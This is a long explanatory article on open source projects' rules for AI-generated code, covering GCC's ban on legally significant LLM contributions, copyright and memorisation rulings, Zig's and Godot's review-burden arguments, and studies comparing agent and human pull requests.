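Matsumoto made patch 9.2.0511 with Claude, but he wrote it to remove unneeded X11 libraries from the GTK4 version, which has no obvious connection with JSON. Debian's *CVE-2026-73071* names the patch that repaired the flaw but not the one that introduced it. The starting number may be slightly wrong. Somebody would have to trace the faulty lines through Vim's history before blaming Claude, and even then a credit in the commit message might refer to other lines.

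The reader's word "re-introduced" fits some of the repairs better, because several were incomplete. Patch 9.2.0561 stopped Vim's feature for completing Python code from running other files in a malicious project. The maintainers had to change the feature again in 9.2.0597, because it could still run code from the file being edited, and in 9.2.0699, because an attacker could hide code in a comment-like description. A fork's developer who backported only the first patch would still have a vulnerable editor. Programmers made incomplete repairs long before LLMs, and Debian's descriptions do not show whether AI helped with these.

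## GCC's ban and the copyright question

EVi's and Vim Classic's developers distrust any security fix that Claude helped write, even if it changes only one line. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) also bans AI-generated code, but it exempts changes that small. GCC translates programs written in C and other languages into processor instructions, and programmers use it to build much of the software that runs on Linux. Its steering committee announced the ban on 29 July 2026, according to the blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026).

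In March, someone asked on GCC's mailing list whether the project had a rule about LLMs, which seemed to be getting very good at fixing bugs. An early draft policy would have refused all AI-generated code because its legal status is unclear and because the drafters believed nobody can hold copyright in it. On 24 April, the committee approved a working group led by Jonathan Wakely and gave it up to three months for a first assessment (GCC, 2026).

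The final rule is looser than the draft. GCC's *AI Policy* bars "legally significant" contributions that include or derive from LLM-generated content. GNU already had a definition of that term, so contributors can tell fairly exactly what the ban covers.

### About 15 lines

The GNU Project's *Legally Significant Changes* sets the threshold for a legally significant change at around 15 lines of code or text. A GNU maintainer needs signed copyright papers from the contributor for changes above that limit. Renaming something throughout a program does not count, however many lines it touches, because it repeats the same change. Bug reports and ideas do not count either.

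The number is a rule of thumb. No American or European statute sets a line threshold, and a court might protect ten unusually original lines or decline to protect forty routine ones.

Suppose the contributor with the crashing game discovers that SDL's code was correct and that GCC compiled it incorrectly. Claude writes a four-line fix for GCC. She may submit it if she labels it with an "Assisted-by:" line, though GCC's maintainers are free to refuse it. If Claude had written a four-line fix for SDL instead, Gordon would have to refuse it.

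She cannot keep doing this for long, because GNU's maintainers count everything a person has contributed over time. The guide tells them to check for earlier changes before they accept another small one. If she follows her four lines with six more in September and eight in November, the third repair brings her total to 18 lines, which is over the limit, even though that repair would have been acceptable alone.

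GNU's maintainers designed this sum for people, and it is awkward to apply to an LLM. A veteran who has written thousands of lines of GCC by hand passed the limit years ago, so the policy, read literally, would never let him send even one line from Claude. The committee presumably wants maintainers to count only his AI-generated lines, but this isn't written in the policy. Ten newcomers could also each send ten lines from Claude, which would put 100 lines by one model into GCC without any of them reaching the limit.

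### Rewriting what the model wrote

The words "derived from" matter most to people who edit AI-generated code before submitting it. If Claude writes a 40-line function and a contributor renames the variables, reorders a few steps and retypes the rest, she still isn't allowed to submit it. Borisov reads the rule this way in *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* and warns that cleaning up a model's work by hand does not make it the contributor's own.

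A contributor who reads Claude's function and writes her own version the next day is harder to judge. The committee allows LLMs for research, debugging and finding bugs, as long as their output stays out of the contribution. She can therefore learn from Claude that GCC reads a value too early and write the repair herself. That settles for GCC a point that Gordon had left unclear in April. But after reading 40 lines of code, she may reproduce more of them than she realises, so it would be safer to ask Claude for an explanation instead of the code.

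### Tests and imported code

GCC's maintainers may accept AI-generated test cases of any length. A test is usually a small program that checks whether the compiler still makes a known mistake. The blog post on the policy explains that a bad test is easier to remove later than bad code. Nothing in the compiler depends on a test, so if someone proves that one came from their private code, the maintainers can delete it right away.

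The policy also exempts code that mainly belongs to another project and that GCC only imports. The committee's example is libsanitizer, which helps programmers find memory errors and comes from LLVM, GCC's main rival. LLVM's contributors may use any AI tool if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*. A contributor could therefore use Claude to write a hundred lines of libsanitizer for LLVM, and GCC's maintainers could import them without breaking their rule.

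Whatever the size of a change, a human who understands it must submit it and be ready to answer questions. A human, not an LLM, must also decide whether to include it. The committee will review the policy by the start of 2027, and may have to act sooner if GNU adopts a position for all its programs.

### Can AI-generated code infringe someone's copyright?

AI-generated code can create two independent copyright problems, which people often treat as one when they argue about AI and licences. An LLM might reproduce code that belongs to somebody else. It might also produce code that isn't protected by copyright, in which case the contributor has no copyright to license.

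The law treats copying by a programmer who uses an LLM much like copying by one who does not. Copyright protects the way somebody wrote a function but not what the function does. In the United States, an owner who sues must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar in its protected parts. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a New York judge dismissed an artist's claims in July 2026 because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his work and book covers that he said the publisher had made with AI.

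Programmers sued GitHub over Copilot, and in 2024 a federal judge dismissed their claims about missing copyright notices because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. The programmers appealed.

A German court went further against an AI company in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, decided on 11 November 2025. It found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics in a form that users could retrieve, and that storing them this way was itself a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI had called such copying a rare bug. According to Mondaq's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*, the court disagreed because when a model has memorised a text, the probability of each next word is often close to 100 per cent, so it gives nearly the same answer every time. The judges also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were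 responsible for what they had asked for. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user.

The judgment covers nine songs, and OpenAI's case is now before a higher court in Munich. Judges may not treat code the same way. A songwriter can choose almost any words, but two competent programmers often write nearly the same loop because there are few sensible ways to write it. The ruling on prompts would do little to protect SDL's maintainers, since they make and distribute new copies themselves if they publish code that an LLM copied.

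The European Union's highest court has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used in its answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the judges, concluded that a chatbot can in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights by retrieving and reusing their news articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that, under the opinion, a chatbot may infringe by giving an answer that follows an article closely enough to replace it or by fetching an article from behind a paywall, but facts remain free to use.

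The judges do not have to follow Szpunar's advice. The right in question belongs only to press publishers, so a programmer whose function appeared in Gemini's answer would have to rely on ordinary copyright. Szpunar also advised the court not to answer the questions about training in this case, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on it are provisional.

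### How often models copy code

In 2021, programmers got Copilot to reproduce a famous function from the game *Quake III Arena*, including the original comments. The function quickly estimates the inverse of a square root, which games need for lighting, and its owner had released it under the GPL. A contributor who had never seen the function could have mistaken Copilot's output for original code.

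Copies like that seem to be uncommon. GitHub estimated in 2021 that about 0.1 per cent of Copilot's suggestions contained text copied word for word from its training data. In 2024 Weiwei Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on a benchmark called LiCoEval, which also counted code that was strikingly similar to existing open source code but not identical. Even the best models produced such code in 0.88 to 2.01 per cent of cases. Most models also failed to name the correct licence, particularly for copyleft code.

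If the LiCoEval rate held for SDL, 200 AI-generated functions would include between two and four that closely matched someone else's code. The number could be much lower or higher, because the models are newer and a repair to SDL is unlike a benchmark task. Models are more likely to memorise famous code such as the *Quake* function, because it appears in thousands of places online. A fix for how SDL handles one unplugged controller probably appears nowhere, so a model would have no copy to memorise.

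Some matches would also not infringe copyright, because the function is too simple to protect or comes from a project whose licence lets SDL use the code if it credits the author. These figures make Gordon's worry about GPL code realistic, but they suggest that most AI-generated patches would not cause the problem he described.

### Can anyone own AI-generated code?

American law is clearer about ownership. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* concluded that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material and that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be its author. People can still own what they add. If a contributor rewrites half of a function Claude wrote, she may have copyright in her changes, and officials or judges decide case by case whether she contributed enough.

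GCC's rule is stricter than American law. The contributor's rewritten half might legally be hers, but GCC would still refuse the function because it derives from Claude's. The rule spares maintainers from judging how much of each patch a human wrote, but it also means they reject some code that its contributor could lawfully license. One contributor had warned of this on the mailing list before the decision. He had fixed many GCC bugs with AI tools, checked and tested every line, and doubted that he could have worked as fast or as well without them.

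American courts agree with the Copyright Office that a work made entirely by AI can't be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. An appeals court ruled against him, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The justices gave no reasons, and they could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*).

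Hardly any programmers work the way Thaler says he did. Most give the model instructions, reject some answers and ask for changes, which is closer to how Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Allen gave the image generator Midjourney at least 624 prompts, then edited the result in Photoshop. The Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture, and he sued. The government argues that his prompts were only ideas and that Midjourney determined how the picture expressed them. The government also says he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had given up his claim to the rest, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*.

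Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported that Allen was still waiting for a ruling in July 2026. The firm expects the ruling to be the first to decide how much human direction is enough for copyright. If Allen wins, a programmer who spends an afternoon steering a coding agent would have a much better claim to own the result.

In the European Union, copyright protects an author's "own intellectual creation", meaning work that reflects a human's free and creative choices. Code that Claude writes from a one-line request would probably fail that test, although the EU's highest court has not yet considered who owns AI output. Under a British rule dating from 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements for creating it. That might be the programmer who wrote the prompt. Lawyers disagree about how this fits with the requirement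 that a work be original, and the government has considered abolishing the rule.

The same patch could therefore have an owner in London and none in New York. SDL and GCC have users in both places.

### Copied code and unowned code in SDL and GCC

If SDL's maintainers merged and released the thirty lines that closely match a GPL driver, and the driver's author noticed a year later, the maintainers could replace the lines within days. Valve could then update the copy of SDL that it supplies on Steam, which would soon fix the problem for Linux games that use that copy. Studios that built SDL directly into their games would have to release updates. They might also owe the author damages for copies they had already sold, since a person can infringe copyright without knowing it. A court would be unlikely to force a studio to publish its game's source code, but the studio could not keep selling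 the version containing the driver's code unless it followed the GPL or reached a settlement.

The same thirty lines would usually do less harm in GCC, which is licensed under version 3 of the GPL. If the driver's author chose that version, or "version 2 or later", GCC's maintainers could distribute the lines and would mainly need to credit him properly. If he allowed only version 2, as many Linux kernel developers do, the maintainers would have to remove the code because the two versions conflict. Code copied from a proprietary program would be as dangerous in GCC as in SDL.

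The positions are reversed when nobody owns the code. Suppose Claude writes 3,000 lines that let SDL support a new virtual reality headset. Anyone could use them for anything, which is nearly what the zlib licence allows. The maintainers could no longer stop people from claiming to have written those lines or from passing off altered versions as the original, but few studios would notice the difference.

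The GPL depends on copyright. A company that distributes a modified GCC must publish its source because it would otherwise have no right to copy the code. But nobody needs permission to copy code without an owner. If Claude wrote 3,000 lines that let GCC produce programs for a new processor, the processor's manufacturer could put those lines into a closed compiler and keep its improvements secret. It could use the "Assisted-by:" label to find Claude's lines.

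How much GCC would lose depends on how useful the AI-generated lines are without the rest of the compiler. People wrote most of GCC, and they keep their rights in it. The Copyright Office confirmed in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that a larger human work keeps its copyright protection when it includes AI-generated material. A company would gain nothing by copying a four-line repair. It would gain more from a large, self-contained component, but GCC's limit of about 15 lines excludes AI-generated contributions of that size.

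Copied code is a greater danger to SDL than code nobody owns, while for GCC the reverse is true. Copied code is rarer but more serious, because a single patch containing it can affect studios that had no part in writing the patch. Almost every purely AI-generated patch to GCC would add some unowned code, but it would take a great many patches, or one very large one, before anyone could profit from that code.

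Licensing may help to explain why LLVM accepts AI-generated code and GCC does not. LLVM has a permissive licence, so its developers have little to lose when nobody owns a contribution. But licensing can't be the whole explanation, since the Linux kernel is copyleft and its maintainers accept such code too.

### "Humans copy too"

Long before LLMs existed, contributors were promising that they had the right to submit their code, and some were wrong. In July 2026 the developers of GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, were also discussing AI. Andreas (2026) wrote on their mailing list that a contributor was more likely to break a licence by carelessly copying from another project than by using an LLM. He thought it would be enough to add a line making contributors responsible for ensuring that generated code is compatible with GHC's licence.

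He may be right about how often each happens. Nobody has measured how much code people paste into open source projects without permission, so there is no human rate to compare with the rates for LLMs.

But a person who copies a function from another project knows that he did it and can look up the licence. A contributor who gets the same function from Claude may not know that it is a copy, so the maintainers can conclude from her promise only that she did not copy it on purpose. She could search the web for distinctive lines, or use a tool that compares suggestions with public code, as Copilot can. These checks would catch the *Quake* function, but they would miss a copy with different variable names or a copy of code that was never public.

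A contributor's promise helps even less with ownership. Another participant in the GHC discussion wrote that all that mattered was that he affirmed he owned the code "intellectually and legally". He can take responsibility for the code by saying so, which maintainers may value when it breaks, but saying he owns the copyright doesn't give him one. If Claude wrote the code and American law recognizes no author for it, the contributor has no copyright to license, however careful and honest he is.

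GHC's maintainers might reasonably accept unowned code, since their compiler has a permissive licence. For GCC, a line about responsibility would not solve the problem with such code.

### From Gentoo to Asahi Linux

Several projects worried about copyright before GCC did. In 2024 the developers of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with AI tools. Harper reports in *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code* that they gave copyright, quality and ethics as reasons. They were open to reconsidering the ban if someone produced a tool without these problems.

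NetBSD's developers, whose operating system has a permissive licence, chose a softer rule that year. They presume that AI-generated code is "tainted" and require written approval before anyone adds it. This presumption suits concerns about copying, because a contributor can try to rebut it by showing where the code came from. It would be less useful to GCC, because AI-generated code can have no copyright owner even if none of it was copied.

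In 2025 the maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decided to decline contributions that they believed included or derived from AI-generated content. They argued that nobody could confidently sign the Developer Certificate of Origin for code of uncertain legal status. GCC's committee used similar language a year later but added the exemptions for small changes and tests. In April 2026 its working group still counted QEMU among the projects with a "preliminary" policy.

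The developers of Guix, a GNU system for installing software, considered exempting AI output that involves no creative choices, such as mechanical conversions of code. The proposal did not pass, according to the blog post on GCC's policy. It would have followed copyright law more closely than a line count does, since a dozen inventive lines may contain more that can be copyrighted than a thousand mechanical ones. But maintainers would have had to decide what is creative in every patch, which is much harder than checking it against a 15-line limit.

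The developers of Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's recent Macs, have the most specific fear about copying. Apple publishes no documentation for much of the hardware, so they work out how it behaves by experiment, and they refuse leaked Apple documents and repair tools. They worry that AI companies may have trained models on such leaks, and that an LLM could therefore pass on Apple's secrets to a contributor who asked an innocent question about a Mac. The project gives contributors who largely rely on an LLM one warning, then bans them permanently for a second offence.

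In their policy, Asahi's developers call it "not impossible" that the training data includes confidential material, but then call it "likely" that models will repeat it. They cite no example. They also argue that copying becomes more likely as a problem becomes more specialised. That is plausible when the only text about a chip is one leaked manual, but if the manual was not in the training data, the model can hardly have memorised it and would have to guess.

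Even a small risk may be too much for Asahi's developers, however. If Apple's lawyers found the company's private code in Asahi, the developers say they could not afford the lawsuit. They would also lose their best defence, that they discovered everything by studying machines they had bought. Rewriting the code might not help. Copyright does not protect facts, but a fact about an unpublished part of a chip can still be a trade secret, and a contributor could reveal one in a single line.

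SDL's maintainers face a milder version of this problem when people submit code for game controllers whose makers publish no documentation. A contributor who works out what each button sends by pressing it and recording the result can explain how she knows. If she gets the same numbers from Claude, she can check them by pressing the buttons, but she cannot tell whether they came from another hobbyist's notes or from the manufacturer's leaked files.

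## Zig, Godot and the cost of reviewing AI-generated code

The maintainers of the Zig programming language and its compiler also refuse AI-generated code, but their main argument for the ban isn't about copyright. Loris Cro, who is in charge of community matters at the Zig Software Foundation, explained the ban on 29 April 2026 in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026). Cro argues that maintainers review a newcomer's pull request partly to find out whether they want to keep working with that person. The maintainers of Godot, a free game engine, gave similar reasons in June when they announced stricter rules.

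### Contributor poker

Cro writes that maintainers can often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to get a contributor's version ready to merge. Zig's maintainers still try to help newcomers finish imperfect pull requests, although maintainers with too many would seem better off rejecting them all.

They do this because most of a contributor's value comes after her first patch. If she stays, she learns the code, needs less help and may take on work that nobody else has time for. Cro's examples are Ryan Liptak, whose work lets Zig users add an icon to a Windows program, and Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library Cro considers invaluable. Reviewing a first patch is a bet that its author will become a contributor like Liptak or Denis. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because poker players say "you play the person, not the cards".

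Zig's maintainers no longer have time to take a chance on every contributor. Some good pull requests have waited a long time for a review, and Cro fears that the contributors lost interest. AI made the backlog worse. He describes patches that did not even compile and first contributions of 10,000 lines. Other contributors sent patches that looked fine until a maintainer asked about them. Some of these contributors had denied using an LLM, but they were evidently giving the maintainer's questions to one and passing back its mistaken answers.

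Cro concedes that this is misuse, and that somebody could use an LLM and still be a good contributor. But he calls it "simply irrational" to bet on LLM users when other newcomers don't carry the same risk. His argument holds even if many LLM users are excellent, as long as they are a worse bet on average and the maintainers are short of time. Maintainers who get very few pull requests could accept his argument and still welcome LLM-assisted contributions.

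The argument also applies to correct code. Suppose a newcomer sends Zig a 40-line fix that Claude wrote. A maintainer spends an hour reviewing it and asks why the code treats one case separately. The newcomer pastes in Claude's answer, which is also correct. Zig gains a fix, but the maintainer still does not know whether the newcomer could find the next bug, or repair this code if it broke. If she had written the code herself, she would have learned something about the compiler from the review, and the maintainer could have better judged her ability.

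Cro gives no figures, so nobody outside the project can check whether LLM users come back less often. A reader raised another doubt in a discussion of *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* on Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers. He had concluded from watching the project that reports of simple bugs get attention sooner than simple fixes, perhaps because the team would rather fix the bugs itself than trust a stranger. If he is right, the maintainers are not spending much time on small patches, whoever writes them.

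### Zig's rule and the faster compiler

Zig's *Code of Conduct* restricts much more than AI-generated code. Contributors must not post anything an LLM wrote, even in paraphrase, or use an LLM to correct their spelling, translate a comment, find a bug or think through an idea that they then write up themselves. People who don't write English may post in their own language and leave readers to translate it.

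Under SDL's April policy, the contributor with the crashing game could ask Claude to find the fault and then write the fix herself. Zig's rule would forbid even asking Claude. Contributor poker partly explains why Zig is stricter, because a maintainer who wants to know how a newcomer thinks has to read the newcomer's own reasoning. It's a weaker reason to refuse an accurate bug report, since a compiler bug affects users no matter how it was found. Zig's maintainers may simply prefer a rule without exceptions to argue about.

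In the spring, the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, changed their own fork of Zig to compile Bun four times as fast. Willison (2026) quotes their announcement that they did not plan to offer the change to Zig because of its ban on LLM-authored contributions. But a Zig core contributor explained that the team would have refused the patch anyway. It changed a stage of compilation that the team had long planned to split into parallel tasks, and splitting it has consequences for the language itself. Zig's maintainers have to consider everybody who uses the language, not just how fast Bun compiles.

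### Godot's backlog

Studios have used Godot to make games such as *Slay the Spire 2*. On 17 February 2026 Rémi Verschelde, one of its main maintainers, complained that "AI slop" pull requests were becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing". PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* (2026) quotes him as saying that maintainers had to second-guess every newcomer's pull request, several times a day, wondering whether a person had written the code and whether the contributor had tested and understood it. The only workable remedy he could think of was more money to pay maintainers.

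Godot had 4,681 open pull requests at the time, according to Cinevva's *Godot maintainers overwhelmed by AI-generated pull requests* (2026). That figure includes handwritten pull requests, and the backlog was a running joke before AI made it worse. The Godot Foundation (2026) blames much of the backlog on a shortage of qualified reviewers, a problem it says it "successfully ignored". It considers part of the backlog healthy because that part comes from caution about adding features.

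Verschelde said in June that the maintainers had merged about 3,700 pull requests over the last two release cycles, and that contributors had disclosed AI use in 47 of them, or 1.27 per cent (Santra, 2026). Some of the 47 were Verschelde's own experiments. Disclosed AI use was therefore rare in the code that Godot's maintainers accepted. They were complaining about the pull requests they had to read and reject, and they have published no count of those.

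### The rules of 30 June

The foundation's explanation is close to Cro's. AI has made it easier to produce a pull request, but reviewing one takes as much work as before, and the number of reviewers hasn't grown. Reviewing is tedious, and volunteers put up with it because they may be teaching a future maintainer. The foundation thinks volunteers will find it much harder to give up their free time if their advice goes to a machine.

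It also states that LLMs can't learn from specific feedback. That is only partly true, because a maintainer can write a correction down for the next coding agent to read, as Brabandt did in Vim's AGENTS.md. But an agent that reads the file won't join the project and take over some of the reviewing.

Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* already discouraged AI and prohibited contributions made entirely with it. Contributors could use it for part of their code if they disclosed this and improved what it produced. On 30 June the foundation announced that people must write all the code themselves. They may use AI for menial jobs such as code completion or find and replace, but must disclose any AI help in writing code. They may not post AI-generated text in discussions, but they may machine-translate their own writing. Contributors still get an automatic ban if they let an AI agent work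 on its own or submit code produced by "vibe coding" (prompting a model with little attention to what it writes).

Under another new rule, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests must get a maintainer's permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of existing code, even if they never use AI. A newcomer can submit a fix for a controller crash immediately, but has to ask before submitting support for a new controller. Maintainers can therefore turn away a 10,000-line first contribution without deciding whether AI wrote it.

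| | Zig | Godot, June 2026 | SDL, April 2026 | sdl2-compat, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated code | Banned | Banned, except minor help that contributors disclose | Banned | Banned |
| Finding a bug with an LLM | Banned | Not mentioned | Allowed if the contributor confirms the bug | Discouraged |
| AI-written comments | Banned | Banned | Not mentioned | Discouraged |
| Machine translation | Banned if an LLM does it | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

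### 121 comments on one merge request

Drupal, a system for running websites, provides an example of how much work one such contribution can create for reviewers. In 2025 a director at Acquia, which sells Drupal services, submitted a merge request (Drupal's term for a pull request) of about 4,500 lines for Canvas, Drupal's visual page builder. It was meant to let people put lists of content on a page. Much of what it did was already possible with Views, the tool Drupal users have relied on for such lists for years.

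One of Drupal's core maintainers reviewed the merge request and made 121 comments in the first round, or about one for every 37 lines. If each comment took five minutes to work out and write, the review took about ten hours. Another maintainer later asked why anyone should spend that much time on a merge request when its author had found none of the 121 problems himself.

Disclosure did not prevent this, since the discussion's title already labeled the code as AI-generated. Godot's limit on newcomers might not have helped either, since a director at a Drupal company had probably contributed before. The reviewer could have saved most of the time by stopping at the title, as a ban would have required, or by asking at the start why the author was not using Views.

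Reviewers often have to point out code that already exists. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, studied 92,042 review comments on AI agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 per cent named something elsewhere in the codebase. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic search missed many references. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, in both people's and agents' pull requests. But a programmer writing 4,500 lines by hand would have had weeks to find out about Views.

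The same maintainer cited a second merge request for Canvas, whose 5,000 lines rebuilt Drupal's existing system for resizing images. Five core maintainers responded to it before somebody restarted the work from scratch. A defender replied that the code was an experiment, written at a Drupal event with maintainers present, and that its authors had always intended to start again. He also thought that critics who had to go back a year for examples had a weak argument. Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, wrote in *AI creates asymmetric pressure on Open Source* that the project had seen some AI slop, but less than curl had. The 121 comments show how much review a bad merge request can take, but such cases may be rare in Drupal.

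### Are AI-generated pull requests worse?

Acceptance rates are a poor guide to the quality of AI-generated code, because often nobody reviews an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of the pull requests that people made with Claude Code. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular repositories, 61 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 16 per cent had any visible human involvement. A developer who runs an agent on their own project can merge the result without review.

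Merging one's own pull requests can also make people look better than agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared the two in five repositories, where almost all the agent pull requests came from an agent called Devin. The merge rate was 41 per cent for agent pull requests and 80 per cent for human ones, but many of the human authors had merged their own work without anyone's approval. When the researchers counted only merges by somebody else, the rates were 39 per cent for agents and 35 per cent for humans.

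METR (2026) avoided this problem by hiding who had written the code. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-generated patches and 47 human ones. The AI patches came from four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, and from OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. Some patches broke other code or did not fix the bug, while others worked but ignored the project's standards.

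The allowance for inconsistency was necessary because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, all of which their own projects had previously merged. The AI models had only one attempt each, while human contributors normally get comments and try again, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Its study does show that Zig's and Godot's maintainers could not have replaced their own reviews with automatic tests, at least with the models of 2025.

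Some faults appear only after a merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs within 30 days of a merge in popular projects. The pull requests dated from late 2024 to June 2025 and came from people or from one of five agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Of the 2,012 merged pull requests from agents, 74 (3.7 per cent) needed a repair, compared with 95 of the 4,063 from people (2.3 per cent). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. A maintainer would therefore see roughly one or two extra repairs per hundred merges.

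*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. It identified agents' work by names and signatures, such as Claude's co-author line, and did not test particular models. Programmers later changed AI-generated and human-written code at similar rates overall, but corrected mistakes in the AI-generated code 46 per cent more often. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

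The 46 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied the methods of several such studies to the same 2,802 merged pull requests and found that Xia and Miller's result depends on how researchers decide which later changes are corrections. In most of their own comparisons, code from agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, went unchanged for longer than human code. This may be because the code was good, or only because nobody had a reason to change it.

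In these studies, merged AI-generated code is slightly worse than human code or about as good. This is consistent with Cro's and Verschelde's complaints, which were mostly about code they never merged.

The burden of reviewing falls mainly on experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared projects' core contributors with everyone else after Copilot's first preview. The core contributors' commits fell by about 30 per cent relative to the others', calculated from the study's coefficient (its text gives 42.9 per cent). They reviewed about 6 per cent more pull requests, though that estimate is statistically weak. Copilot was then an autocompletion tool, so the study does not measure the effects of later coding agents.

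### Can AI do the reviewing?

If AI can write code, maintainers could also use it for some of the reviewing. A Drupal developer made this case in *Run an experiment to test AI review of Merge Requests*, which proposes "fighting fire with fire". An AI reviewer might have flagged within a minute that somebody was rebuilding Views, and the author could have started again before a person read any of the code.

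The best evidence so far on AI reviewers is discouraging. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began to use GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025 with 1,902 who did not. Those who used it went on to review about 10 per cent more pull requests, with about 14 per cent more comments on each. People's pull requests got through slightly faster, while those from bots took longer. Most of the bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, so the result for bots is weak evidence about coding agents.

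A quick first review may have encouraged people to send more changes, each of which a human still had to approve. But the maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and some may have adopted it because they already expected more work. A better AI reviewer could also change the result, particularly if maintainers trusted it to reject bad pull requests on its own. Godot's rules would let it filter the queue, but a person would still have to approve every remaining pull request.

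### The good newcomers

Godot's permission rule and Zig's ban both exclude people the maintainers would have welcomed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that one newcomer may use AI heavily and still understand and check her change, while another leaves the explaining and checking to the maintainers. Cro and the Godot Foundation know this, but they would have to talk to each newcomer to tell which kind she is, and that takes the time they are trying to save.

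The same paper cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up 49 per cent of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7 per cent of the commits. Maintainers who discourage them therefore lose little code, but may lose people who would have become regular contributors. In another survey, about 30 per cent of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them.

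Most newcomers' work is also better than Verschelde's complaint might suggest. In the projects it examined, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 78.4 per cent of the pull requests written without AI by contributors with no established share of the code, compared with 89.7 per cent for the most established contributors. Among AI-assisted pull requests, newcomers' were merged more often than those of the most established contributors, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that newcomers' use of AI usually causes trouble.

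A member of the group that mentors Drupal's new contributors used Cro's reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. She wrote that getting people to start contributing is hard, so she would welcome any tool that led a few more of them to stay, because one might eventually become a key maintainer. Her group asks beginners who use an LLM to think about the risks and tell their reviewers. If LLMs help beginners through the difficult first weeks, Zig's ban could leave its maintainers with fewer promising contributors. Neither she nor Cro has figures to settle the question.

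Godot's permission rule is milder than Zig's ban in this respect. A talented newcomer can fix four bugs, or describe her feature to a maintainer before building it. Asking first might save her weeks of work on something the project doesn't want, if an overworked maintainer has time to answer.

### If the code is good

The models in METR's study were more than a year old by December 2026, and agents improved a lot in that time. Agents can test their own work, so patches that do not compile should become rare. Maintainers who banned AI only because the code was bad would then have to reconsider.

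Like some critics of SDL's ban, one Perl programmer thinks only the code should count. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues used AI on modules in CPAN, Perl's public library. In reply to critics of this work, he wrote that "It was generated by AI" is "not a technical objection". A human maintainer reviews every pull request before merging it. The 575 pull requests averaged about 27 a day, which leaves little time to review each one unless many people share the work.

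His project differs from Zig because the people who generate the changes also maintain the modules. They can stop whenever the reviewing becomes too much, and they don't have to work out whether an unfamiliar contributor can be trusted. A stranger who sends 27 patches a day to Godot takes up other people's free time even if all 27 are correct, because somebody still has to read them, decide whether Godot needs them and keep them working for years.

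If models become reliable enough, a maintainer could also ask Claude for the fix himself, and he would need only a clear description of the bug from the stranger. Her AI-generated patch would save him a few minutes of prompting, but he would still have to check it, and he would know less about how she produced it than if he had written the prompts himself.

Cro's point about training therefore still holds if models improve, as long as Zig needs new maintainers. So does his wish for contributors who take responsibility for their code after the merge, though the evidence on that is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the repairs to agents' work came from the same agent, which suggests that heavy users of AI can often get their code fixed. But "the same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, so a different person may have been using it.

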